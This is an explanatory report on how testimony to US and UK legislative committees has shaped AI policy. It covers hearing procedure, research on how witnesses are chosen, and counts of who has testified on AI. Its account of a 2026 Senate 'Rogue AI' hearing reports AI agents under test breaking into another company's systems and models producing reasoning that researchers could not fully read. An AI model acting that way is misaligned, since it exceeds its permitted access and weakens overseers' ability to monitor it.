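# How expert testimony to legislative committees has shaped AI policy

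## How legislative committees take evidence

A legislative committee is a small group of legislators to which the full chamber assigns a subject, such as science or homeland security. Committees question officials, work on bills, and take evidence from outsiders. Oral evidence, which Americans call testimony, is what a witness says to a committee in a hearing, usually in public. Written evidence is a document submitted alongside a hearing or in answer to an open call. Committees in Washington and Westminster have gathered a great deal of both on artificial intelligence. What a witness can achieve depends heavily on procedure, which determines who picks the question, who testifies, how long each person may speak, and whether anyone has to act afterwards.

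Legislators ask outsiders for evidence because they rarely know the subject themselves. The political scientists Ban, Park and You titled the opening chapter of *Hearings on the Hill* "Members of Congress Are Politicians, Not Experts". Their first example is the coronavirus. The word came up in two congressional hearings in all of 2019 and in more than fifty in the first two weeks of March 2020, as members tried to work out what they faced. Congress once had more technical staff, but in 1995 it abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on new technologies. In Britain, parliamentarians worry that ministers have far more scientific advisers than Parliament does. Geddes (2018), in *Committee Hearings of the UK Parliament*, describes taking evidence as one way to narrow that gap.

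Companies, think tanks and campaign groups supply information because they hope to influence policy, as Ban, Park and You note in *How Are Politicians Informed?* Committees therefore learn much of what they know from people with a stake in what they decide.

### One American hearing

On 30 September 2026 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". An AI agent is a system that carries out computer tasks on its own. In July, agents being tested by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

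The subcommittee's chair, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, chose the hearing's subject. Chairs control the schedule and the agenda. Senators planning a hearing consider the information they need and "the points they wish to communicate", according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a set of guides by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Hawley already had points to communicate. The day before the hearing, he announced a bill to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

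Witnesses testify only by invitation. Committee staff identify candidates and often interview them, and the two parties usually agree on the list. If the majority excludes the minority's choices, Senate rules let minority members demand at least one day of testimony from their own witnesses, though the Congressional Research Service notes that they seldom invoke the rule formally. The House has a similar rule, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) calls a "backstop." The threat of an extra day helps the minority negotiate.

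Hawley also invited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation arrived on the Friday, five days before the hearing. A subcommittee can subpoena a reluctant witness, but this one went ahead without Altman and heard five others:

- Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do
- Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models
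- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University
- Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm
- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project

Senate witnesses must generally file a written statement at least a day before the hearing, and committees seldom limit its length. For the hearing *Rogue AI* (2026), a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee posted the statements on its hearing page. METR also published one of them, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), which opens with a plea that policymakers have "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems have done. In the House, witnesses from outside government must also disclose federal grants and contracts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015), this requirement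 is meant to help members judge the testimony.

At the hearing, each witness gives a short spoken version of their written testimony, commonly about five minutes long, though each committee sets its own limit. Hawley's witnesses first took an oath, which is more common at investigative hearings than at legislative ones. Members then ask questions, often drafted by staff. Senators commonly alternate between the parties in order of seniority, and some Senate committees limit each senator to five minutes per witness in the first round. House rules guarantee every committee member five minutes with each witness.

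Short, vivid answers are effective under those limits. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how soon AI systems might communicate in ways that people cannot read, and Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months." Liu (2026) reported the exchange in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The answer sounds broader than the evidence behind it, which was that researchers studying one OpenAI model the year before had seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that they could not fully follow. Witnesses can include such qualifications more easily in their written statements.

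Senators can send witnesses further questions in writing after a hearing, and the answers may go into the printed record. The House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025) is a complete record of a House hearing on whether Congress should override state AI laws. It contains each witness's spoken and prepared testimony, letters and articles that members submitted, and written questions that the chair, Darrell Issa, later sent to three of the four witnesses.

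The Congressional Research Service explains in *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) that a committee need not report a bill after a hearing, and that if it does write one, it need not draw on anything the witnesses said. Political scientists separate referral hearings, which concern a specific bill, from non-referral hearings, which explore a subject without one. The "Rogue AI" hearing was non-referral, since Hawley had not yet introduced his liability bill. Ban and colleagues expect committees to seek more expert analysis in non-referral hearings, because the chair has no public position to defend. But Hawley had taken a position the day before, so a non-referral hearing does not always mean that the chair is undecided.

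### One British inquiry

Each government department has a House of Commons select committee that examines its spending, administration and policy. These committees usually have eleven members from several parties. Separate committees go through bills line by line, so a select committee's main product is a report.

Members of a British select committee choose what to investigate, such as the regulation of AI, and publish terms of reference that set out the inquiry's scope and purpose. They often then issue an open call for written evidence. Academics, think tanks, lobby groups and interested individuals commonly respond, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Outsiders without connections can submit evidence more easily than in Washington because they don't need a member to sponsor their submission. In the House hearing on state AI laws, every outside letter entered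 the record because a named member submitted it.

Witnesses attend oral sessions by invitation, and a long inquiry may hold many of these sessions. Committees can "send for persons, papers and records", and Parliament can punish an untruthful witness for contempt. Geddes found in *What does ‘evidence’ mean to MPs and officials* that MPs value balance on a panel and sometimes compare themselves to a jury. One official told Geddes that "when we say evidence, what we mean is testimony". Something that somebody has told the committee therefore counts as evidence, which is a much looser standard than a scientist's. MPs learn from a balanced panel that two views exist, but they learn rather less about which one has better support.

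An inquiry usually ends with a report, according to UK Parliament's definition of *Inquiry*. The report makes numbered recommendations based on the evidence the committee has collected. The government usually has 60 days to reply, according to UK Parliament, and may reject every recommendation. Geddes cites a count by Meghan Benton and Meg Russell, who followed seven committees between 1997 and 2010 and found that the government accepted 40% of their recommendations. The rate was 55% for small changes and 14% for large ones. Ministers may already have planned some of the changes they accepted.

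Canadian House of Commons committees call witnesses both for general studies and for bills that they then amend clause by clause. European Parliament committees amend laws that the European Commission has proposed. One member, the rapporteur, drafts the committee's position, so experts often have as much influence through meetings with the rapporteur's office as through public hearings.

### What else a hearing is for

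Public evidence is only part of what legislators hear. They often get information in private, which would be enough if information were all they wanted. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported the senator's plan for a closed session in September 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and two other experts. OpenAI spoke of "dozens of meetings" with members of Congress in the weeks before the "Rogue AI" hearing.

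A public hearing leaves a record that journalists, opponents and later committees can check. In 2023, however, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed "AI Insight Forums", which many technology executives attended. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue that the secrecy contributed to the failure of AI legislation because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals. Both run an advocacy group and have testified to Congress, so they have some stake in public hearings. Their complaint about the missing record is sound, but their claim about legislation is much weaker. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's public AI hearings that year didn't lead to a major AI law either.

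Hearings also put pressure on companies. Altman's absence became news because Hawley announced it. Earlier that month Hawley had opened a probe of OpenAI with a letter in which he called its handling of the test "reckless", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A company facing such attention may change its conduct before any bill exists.

Members also use hearings to advertise their positions, sometimes through their titles, before any witness has spoken. Issa's hearing on state laws was subtitled "A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" The House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026), on 1 December, was headed "Innovation at Work", while a Senate hearing two months earlier was titled "Rogue AI". A witness could give the same accurate description of AI models at each of these hearings and leave quite different impressions.

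### Framing the problem

Those titles are examples of framing, which means choosing which features of AI count as the problem and so implying who should act and how. Much of the argument over AI is about two broad descriptions of what could go wrong. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, large-scale disaster or a permanent loss of human control. Near-term harms are those that existing systems already cause or could soon cause, such as discrimination, fraud, deepfakes and loss of privacy.

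Each description of the danger supports a different law. If the worry is loss of control, it makes sense to test the most capable models before a disaster, and a bill from Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy do so. Hank Johnson, the senior Democrat at Issa's hearing, described children who had died or gone to hospital after using chatbots. He wanted to protect families' right to sue under state law, which a broad federal override could remove. Issa saw regulation itself as the danger, because roughly a thousand state bills could slow American firms while China caught up. That view supports a single light federal standard and limits on the states.

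The categories overlap. The "adverse AI incidents" in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill include both loss of control and damage to civil liberties and labour markets. Witnesses can also frame the same event differently. Hobbhahn called the recent agent incidents "warning shots" and argued for independent testing throughout a model's development. Ohm saw a gap in the law because hacking statutes often require proof of human intent, and urged strict liability for serious damage so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Gaudette thought AI was mostly making familiar attacks on industrial systems faster and easier, and asked for better information-sharing and a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack.

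### A ladder of uptake

Uptake is the appearance of a witness's claim or proposal in a legislator's words, a committee report, a bill or a law. Those four places make a ladder:

1. A member repeats the claim.
2. A committee report adopts it.
3. A bill contains it.
4. A law enacts it.

A proposal can skip stages. Many American hearings produce no report, so an idea may pass straight from a senator's remarks into a bill, while a British committee's proposal can remain only a recommendation for years. Proposals also tend to change along the way, and a law may keep a witness's phrase but drop the part that would have made it effective.

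Members sometimes credit witnesses explicitly. At a Senate hearing in September 2023, Blumenthal said he could tie the proposals in his AI framework to "specific comments made by Sam Altman or others". This is good evidence that he found the testimony useful, or at least useful to cite, but not that the framework would have been different without it.

A match at any rung does not prove that the witness caused it. Hawley's September letter to OpenAI repeated a warning by three Anthropic researchers of a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade, but the researchers had spoken in public, not to the committee. Timing can also rule a witness out, as when Ohm urged Congress to hold AI developers liable the day after Hawley had announced a liability bill. Ohm would have a better claim to some of the credit if the final text went beyond Hawley's recklessness standard to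 strict liability, though other people could have suggested the same change. A chair may also shape the testimony by inviting the witnesses most likely to recommend a policy the chair already favours.

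## How committees choose their witnesses

One hearing can't show whether Hawley's choice of witnesses was typical. Ban and colleagues assembled a much larger record of 74,082 House, Senate and joint committee hearings between 1960 and 2018, with 755,540 witnesses. They sorted the witnesses into 18 types by employer, matching each affiliation against more than a million names from lobbying disclosures, campaign donations and similar lists. *Who Testifies in Congress?*, their later book (Ban, Park and You, 2024), has slightly lower totals of 731,810 witnesses at 74,077 hearings from 1961 onwards, probably because it leaves out the roughly 3% of witnesses with no recorded employer.

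| Type of witness | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Federal officials ("bureaucrats") | 25.0 | Department of Defense |
| State and local government | 10.6 | A mayor |
| Congress itself | 9.8 | Congressional Budget Office |
| Membership associations | 9.4 | Veterans of Foreign Wars |
| Corporations | 8.9 | Ford |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5 | MIT |
| Nonprofits | 7.5 | Environmental Defense Fund |
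| Trade associations | 6.5 | Chamber of Commerce |
| Citizens | 2.8 | A local resident |
| Labour unions | 2.3 | AFL-CIO |
| Healthcare | 1.7 | American Hospital Association |
| Agriculture | 1.6 | American Farm Bureau |
| Lawyers and lobbyists | 1.3 | American Bar Association |
| Native American groups | 1.2 | National Congress of American Indians |
| Schools | 1.1 | A school superintendent |
| Judiciary | 0.9 | A district court |
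| Religious groups | 0.6 | US Catholic Conference |
| International | 0.4 | World Bank |

Federal officials fill a quarter of the witness seats. Corporations, trade associations and farm groups together fill 17%, twice the share of think tanks and universities. The researchers' share has risen slowly over the decades, while the shares of membership associations and local governments have fallen.

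Congress now also hears roughly a fifth as many witnesses as it did at its peak in the two years from 1977, when the House heard 29,665. One likely reason is that Congress sharply cut the number of subcommittees in 1995.

The mix of witnesses varies widely between committees. Officials dominate at Armed Services and Foreign Affairs, while business witnesses are more common at Energy and Commerce, Banking, Agriculture and Small Business. Several committees can claim jurisdiction over parts of AI policy, so who is likely to testify depends partly on which committee holds the hearing.

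### Counting analytical words

Ban and colleagues wanted to know which witnesses supply analytical information, meaning testable statements about what a policy would do, as opposed to anecdote or personal experience. There was too much testimony to read, so they counted keywords. They took these from a dictionary of terms connected with reasoning, from words that members of Congress tend to use when seeking information, and from similar word stems. A witness's score is the share of keywords among all the words they spoke at a hearing. The team scored House transcripts from 1997 to 2016.

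Federal officials and researchers scored highest, and unaffiliated citizens and religious groups scored lowest, after adjusting for committee and subject. The gap between officials and citizens is 1.7 percentage points, or about 32 extra keywords in an average testimony of 1,923 words.

This ordering is plausible, but a word count doesn't measure whether statements are true. A witness who confidently predicted the wrong effect of a licensing law could score higher than an engineer who described a failed safety test they had watched, even if the committee learned more from the engineer. The measure probably reflects the habits of people who write reports for a living as well as what they know.

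### Before and after a bill

Ban, Park and You argue in *How Congress Gathers Information* (2025) that legislators pick witnesses who suit their goals, but that their incentives sometimes favour a more serious search for expertise. They expect committees to search more seriously when the chair has no bill to defend, when one party controls both Congress and the White House, and when party leaders leave committees enough staff to do so.

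Ban and colleagues estimated how the mix of witnesses at legislative hearings in the House changed when the chair attached a bill. They adjusted for the committee, the subject (one of 21 broad topics) and the two-year Congress in which the hearing took place. Without these adjustments, if the Agriculture Committee held many hearings on bills and also invited many farmers, bills would seem to attract farmers.

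Hearings on a bill had more witnesses, and more types of witness, than hearings without one. They had larger shares of witnesses from unions, trade associations and membership groups, and smaller shares of federal officials, researchers and corporate witnesses.

Ban and colleagues attribute this to what the chair wants to learn. A chair exploring a subject needs to know what would work, whereas a chair with a bill needs to know who will support or oppose it. That is a reasonable reading, but the records list invitations without giving the reasons for them. Unions and trade associations may instead push harder to testify once a draft bill threatens their members.

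Under either explanation, the sequence matters for AI policy because companies and researchers have their best chance to describe the problem while it is still open, while groups that represent workers or whole industries get their largest role after someone has drafted a solution.

### When the president is from the other party

Federal officials know a lot about how a law would work in practice, but they answer to the president, so a House majority from the other party has a reason not to call them as witnesses. When the House majority and the president are from different parties, which is how Ban and colleagues define divided government, officials' share of witnesses is 2.6 percentage points lower. The share from think tanks and universities is 2 points higher, an increase of about a fifth over its 9.3% average, and the share from within Congress is about 1 point higher.

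The fall in officials testifying under divided government occurs mainly on subjects the president cares about, which Ban and colleagues measured by how often each subject came up in State of the Union speeches. Divided government makes little difference on low-priority subjects.

These estimates rest on fewer political changes than the number of hearings suggests. Every House hearing in a given Congress takes place under the same party split, so Ban and colleagues had to compare different Congresses, which they did within each presidency. Between 1960 and 2018, the House changed hands during a presidency only under Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama. All three began with their own party in control of the House and later lost it. Some of the measured effect could therefore come from how long the president had been in office rather than from divided government.

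The same sequence is about to repeat. As Hendrix and Jackson note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026), Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. A Republican will still be in the White House. If the historical pattern holds, committees will call slightly fewer federal officials and slightly more researchers to testify about AI. With five witnesses per hearing, a rise of 2 percentage points in researchers' share of witnesses would mean one more researcher in every ten hearings.

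### The end of the Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972, wrote reports at the request of committees. In 1995, the new Republican majority in the House, led by Speaker Newt Gingrich, stopped the office's funding as part of a drive to shrink government that also cut the committees' own staff.

After committees lost their in-house experts, they might have invited more outside experts to make up for it, or fewer because they had lost the people who knew whom to call.

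The closure affected some committees much more than others, which allowed Ban and colleagues to treat it as a natural experiment. Between 1990 and 1995 the House Small Business Committee asked the office for one report, while Energy and Commerce and Science, Space and Technology asked for 55. Ban and colleagues compared those two heavy users with the other House committees and checked whether the difference between the groups changed after 1995. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affected all committees equally. It assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends if the office had survived, and their trends were parallel in the three Congresses before the reform.

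Before the reform, researchers averaged 7.3% of witnesses. Afterwards, their share in the two affected committees fell by at least 24% relative to the other committees, or a little under 2 percentage points, and stayed lower in the following Congresses. The total number of witnesses in the two committees also fell but soon recovered.

Ban and colleagues suggest staff cuts as a possible reason outside experts didn't fill the gap. Besides writing reports, the office's staff had helped committees understand the research and judge between experts who disagreed, and committees had come to trust them. Before an outside scientist can testify, someone has to identify a suitable one, check their work and prepare them for the hearing, and by 1995 there were fewer committee staff to do this. Every committee lost staff, so the cuts alone can't explain why these two committees fell behind the rest, but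 they may explain why the two couldn't recover.

Two committees are a small basis for a conclusion. Both dealt heavily with science and the regulation of industry, and the new majority may have wanted fewer academics on those subjects in particular. If preferences changed only in those committees, the effect would look the same in the data as the loss of the office. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that Congress can close an expert agency and get the same advice from witnesses.

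### Proposals for new capacity on AI

On 29 October 2026, four House Democrats and the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced a bill to revive the agency as the Congressional Office of Technology. The lead sponsor, Mark Takano, said in an announcement from Representative Don Beyer's office, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), that Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future".

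The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks, as Will reported in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (2026). It could borrow scientists and engineers from universities, industry or research groups for up to a year. The bill specifies no budget, although supporters most recently asked for $6 million. Similar bills failed in earlier Congresses, and this one had about two months left to pass.

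An answer within two weeks would suit a committee preparing a hearing. The one-year secondments could bring in people who have worked on current AI systems, which permanent staff might not have done. But trust between the old office and its committees took time to build, and an engineer on leave from an AI company would be advising Congress on a matter in which their employer has a stake.

In *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists stresses instead that a new office will last only if members bring it their questions. The Small Business Committee made one request in about five years, which suggests that the worry is justified.

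Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, defends the old office as a source of information other than the industry. Moran counts one lobbyist from six large technology companies for every 1.5 members of Congress. The evidence from 1995 supports part of this argument, since researchers' share of witnesses fell when the office closed. But Ban and colleagues tracked only that share and the total number of witnesses in the affected committees, so their results don't show whether company witnesses replaced the researchers.

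Other proposals would create a new body to hold hearings. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, wants a bipartisan select committee on AI in the Senate, as Keith reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (2026). In Congress, a select committee is a special panel for a particular subject, unlike the departmental select committees at Westminster.

John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, took up the idea on 19 November in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race for majority leader (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He argued that such a committee would help the Senate keep pace with the technology, and that it would put a "constant spotlight" on AI and so position Democrats as the party that Americans trust. A panel with the second purpose would have reason to prefer witnesses who attract attention. The next day, Associated Press' *Senator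 proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to set up guardrails.

Also in November, *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, proposed a panel drawn from both chambers. The think tank is specifically concerned about automated AI research and development, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It considers the threat urgent enough to justify decisive action by Congress.

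A joint committee would let one group of staff get to know the field, whereas several committees now search for witnesses separately. The history of the old office shows the advantage of this. But a committee created because of one danger has already decided much of how the issue is framed before it invites its first witness. Experts who think the danger is exaggerated, or that discrimination and fraud matter more, would start at a disadvantage.

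Baird, a senior fellow at the same think tank, would prefer a commission that delivers a first report in six months. Baird's *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026) proposes that leaders of congressional committees sit on it alongside former officials, public interest groups, independent experts and AI developers. The developers would help write the recommendations, which would give them much more power than a witness has. Baird's main precedent is the 9/11 Commission, which drew on the work of a task force convened by the foundation that Baird ran at the time.

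### How British committees build a list

Geddes compiled a database of everyone who gave oral evidence to UK House of Commons select committees in the 2013–14 parliamentary session. It covers 1,238 committee sessions and 3,225 witnesses, an average of fewer than three per session. About three-quarters of the witnesses were men, and most came from London and the south of England.

Geddes (2023) reports in *Good Evidence* that civil servants and others from the public sector made up 37% of witnesses, nonprofits 23%, the private sector 17%, and academics and members of the government 8% each. Public officials appear so often because a committee has to understand the government's position before it can scrutinise it. The academics' share is similar to the American figure for researchers, but the two are only loosely comparable because the American category also includes think tanks.

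Geddes also looked at how committees compile such lists. The earlier study drew on 14 weeks of fieldwork in the House of Commons Committee Office and 43 interviews. For *Good Evidence*, Geddes interviewed 26 MPs and 24 officials during a fellowship in Parliament in 2021 and 2022. The MPs who agreed to talk probably take committee work more seriously than those who didn't, so the typical MP may prepare less than these interviews suggest.

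An open call for written evidence ought to bring in unfamiliar names, but it can produce too much for MPs to read closely. One official told Geddes that an inquiry can easily receive 500 or 600 pages. MPs skim them or "cherry pick", as one put it, and rely on staff to summarise the rest.

Staff look first at who wrote a submission, but they also consider why the author sent it and how members will receive it. When time is short, they treat a known organisation's name as a sign of credibility. One official described starting with the government's submission, then reading those from the main organisations in the field and following up anyone they cite. This is an efficient way to learn a subject, but the search starts with people who are already established. Another official admitted that relying on names creates "a bit of a bias" and that staff may overlook useful evidence from smaller groups.

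Officials follow up references and ask how an organisation reached its conclusions, but Geddes found that their methods for judging research were less developed than those for judging sources. Presentation also matters, because clear headings, bold recommendations and plain English make a submission easier to use. One committee chair admitted to taking confident writing more seriously.

Witnesses need a different skill in the oral session. Officials told Geddes that a hearing's success depends mainly on whether witnesses engage the MPs, and a chair said that "the best sessions are those that keep you awake". Good witnesses keep their answers short, understand the politics, offer solutions and admit what they don't know.

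A witness's performance in person also affects the final report, because MPs remember what they heard and staff listen for quotable lines. But one official said it was relatively unusual for a completely new idea to emerge at that stage. Another said that by then, staff who have analysed the written evidence should already know the report's structure and roughly what it will recommend. A well-argued written submission can therefore shape the report's outline, so measuring influence by counting quotations will overrate witnesses who are quoted because they performed well.

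Committees increasingly want witnesses who differ in sex, background and region as well as in opinion, and they give more weight to personal experience of a policy. Both are reasons to look beyond the usual witnesses, but a wider search takes time, and the officials Geddes interviewed had very little.

AI makes these shortcuts riskier. The group with the best evidence on a new model may be two years old and unknown to committee staff, while a famous computer scientist can get an invitation to discuss employment law. Staff who had worked in the field would be better at spotting both problems.

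### What carries over to AI hearings

The American data end in 2018 and the British data in 2014, well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A larger limitation may be that Ban and colleagues ran their regressions only on legislative hearings in the House, while many of the best-known AI hearings have taken place in the Senate.

They also defined legislative hearings more narrowly than the term suggests, classing a hearing as oversight or investigation if its description contained any of a list of words, including "impact", "information" and "review". A general hearing on the impact of AI could therefore easily fall outside the analysis. The investigations of AI companies and chipmakers that Hendrix and Jackson list among Democrats' plans for 2027 would too.

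In the historical data, federal officials were among the most analytical witnesses, but the companies that build the most capable AI models hold much of the knowledge about them. Baird notes that the government had only started to develop its own ability to evaluate AI risks, in an institute at the Commerce Department. A committee that replaces an official with a company scientist may gain technical knowledge but also introduce a conflict of interest. The 18 witness types group that scientist with a company's head of government relations.

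Given those limits, the effect of a bill on who testifies is the finding most likely to hold for AI. It comes from hearings covering nearly six decades, and the reasons for it don't depend on the technology. If Congress moves from exploring AI to marking up bills, unions and trade associations should make up a larger share of witnesses. The effect of divided government has weaker support and is too small to notice at any one hearing. For example, Hawley's "Rogue AI" panel had no federal official on it, even though one party controlled the House, the Senate and the White House.

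These figures don't predict what the witnesses will say. Ban and colleagues considered estimating witnesses' ideology from campaign donations but decided against it, because many witnesses never donate and organisations of the same type often disagree. A chair can invite a professor who thinks AI may kill everyone or one who thinks that fear is absurd, and either would count as one researcher.

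## Who has given evidence on AI, and who funds them

The Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024. The first three were about regulating AI in general, and the others covered journalism, election deepfakes and the views of company insiders. Leach (2026) analysed all six in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* and concluded that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry".

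Leach writes that industry made up "ten of sixteen participants", but the table at the end of the paper lists 21 people. The sixteen is probably a slip, since leaving out any one hearing would still leave 17 or 18. Leach also labelled each person, and the labels support several different totals.

| Who counts as industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People labelled only as tech industry | 8 | 38 |
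| Also people with a joint label, such as "Academia, Tech Industry" | 11 | 52 |
| Also people labelled as formerly in the industry | 13 | 62 |
| Also media companies and their trade associations | 16 | 76 |

The second row adds Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and Margaret Mitchell, three researchers with industry ties. Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, had signed an open letter in 2023 asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for at least six months. The third row adds Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee. Both appeared at the hearing for insiders, where senators wanted to hear from people who no longer answered to a company. A count that groups them with Sam Altman measures knowledge of the industry more than loyalty to it. The labels may also undercount former employees by one, because David Evan Harris, whom Leach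 lists as formerly in civil society, had worked at Meta.

The narrow count of eight is the best of the four for showing who spoke on behalf of technology companies, but those eight weren't spread evenly across the hearings. Three ran small firms that work on deepfakes, and all three testified at the hearing on election deepfakes. Such firms can gain from rules that create demand for detection tools, a different interest from that of a company building a general-purpose model. The other five, from OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft, filled five of the nine seats at the three hearings on general regulation. Leach's "overwhelmingly" is too strong for the whole series, but companies did hold most of the seats when senators were deciding what kind of law to write.

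### The same count for other committees

Counting each witness once per inquiry, under the first current job in the witness list, makes these hearings easier to compare with others. "Technology" covers companies that make or sell digital technology, and the consultants, investors and trade bodies connected to them. "Research" covers universities, research institutes and think tanks. "Civil society" covers charities, campaign groups and professional bodies. "Public" covers ministers, officials, regulators and publicly funded services.

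Four British inquiries have published enough to count:

- The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) lists 41 oral witnesses.
- The Commons science committee heard 33 people in 2023 for the inquiry that UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* documents.
- The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, heard 24 between July 2025 and February 2026. The later sessions appear in UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*.
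- The Commons business committee heard 30 between April and July 2026 for its inquiry on *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*.

US House hearings are much smaller. The Energy and Commerce Committee heard four witnesses on AI regulation in May 2025, and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee heard four at its "Innovation at Work" hearing in December 2026. The Oversight and Accountability Committee's December 2023 hearing, *White House Policy on AI* (2024), had five.

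| Inquiry or hearing | Technology | Other business | Research | Civil society | Unions | Public | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lords, 2023–24 | 17 | 3 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 41 |
| Commons science, 2022–24 | 7 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 33 |
| Human rights, 2025–26 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 24 |
| Commons business, 2026 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 30 |
| Senate "Oversight of AI", 2023–24 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
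| House oversight, December 2023 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| House commerce, May 2025 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| House science, December 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Some of these placements are arguable. John McDermid chairs a software company and is a professor at York. He counts as technology only because the Lords list puts the company first. Siemens could go in either business column. The Senate figure for technology is nine here rather than eight because Mitchell was working for Hugging Face. Reclassifying one person changes a share by two to five percentage points in the larger inquiries, but by 25 points on a House panel of four.

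The technology sector had 41% of the seats in the Lords inquiry and between 21% and 27% in the other three British inquiries. The inquiries' subjects probably explain part of the difference. The Lords wanted to know how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, would develop over the next three years, and the people building them were an obvious source. The human rights committee asked about harm to the public, and it gave a quarter of its seats to charities, campaigners and professional bodies.

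Even so, business is more prominent in these inquiries than in British committee work generally. Businesses of all kinds took 49 of the 128 British seats, or 38%, compared with 17% for the private sector in Geddes's database of Commons witnesses from 2013–14. Researchers had a quarter of the AI seats, compared with 8% for academics in the older data. Geddes sorted witnesses differently, so the exact gaps are unreliable, but both are large. Ministers and other public officials had a smaller share in the AI inquiries, 27% compared with 45%.

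The 128 seats went to 118 people. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, each appeared at three of the four inquiries. Six others appeared at two. This fits what committee staff told Geddes about relying on names they already know. Experienced witnesses know what a committee can use, but an MP who hears the same expert at three inquiries may mistake one opinion for a consensus.

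### Why a label doesn't reveal a side

On House panels, the balance between the two parties' witnesses often matters more than the mix of jobs the witnesses hold. The printed record of the December 2023 hearing lists one of the five witnesses, Rumman Chowdhury of Harvard, as the "Minority Witness". The May 2025 hearing also had one witness for the Democrats, according to the R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation*.

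The two witnesses in the research column at that hearing took opposing sides, so the column is a poor guide to opinion. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked Congress for a moratorium on "excessive" AI regulation by the states. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, spoke for the other side, which saw the states as the only check on those companies while Congress failed to act. In a memo, the Republican majority had asked how the EU's AI Act served "as a cautionary tale for overregulation". With four witnesses, two of them researchers, the hearing was closer to a debate with uneven sides than a search for neutral expertise.

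Former executives cause the opposite problem. *US Lawmakers Probe AI's Role in Energy and Climate* (Iyer, 2025) lists Eric Schmidt, who testified at a House hearing on AI and energy in April 2025, as chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group. The rule used for the table would classify him as a researcher, although he ran Google for a decade.

### Written evidence

Of the 119 numbered written submissions the Lords inquiry published, roughly a fifth came from technology companies, their investors and their trade bodies, half the share those groups had in the oral sessions. Nearly a quarter, 28 submissions, came from publishers, record companies, picture agencies, and the unions and societies that represent writers, artists and musicians. Only two of the 41 oral witnesses came from such organisations: Dan Conway of the Publishers Association and Richard Mollet of the information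 company RELX, who shared a panel with two lawyers.

Copyright holders had a strong reason to write, because AI companies had trained models on their work without paying. Only people who care enough respond to an open call, and one well-organised industry can produce dozens of similar letters. The committee may have been right to hear the argument from two people rather than twenty-seven. Copyright had a small share of the oral sessions, but the committee still devoted a whole chapter of its report to it.

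Some powerful organisations also gave the Lords only written evidence, including OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm that invests in AI. Companies that don't appear in person avoid follow-up questions in public. Committees list who gave evidence but not whom they invited, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI declined to appear or wasn't asked.

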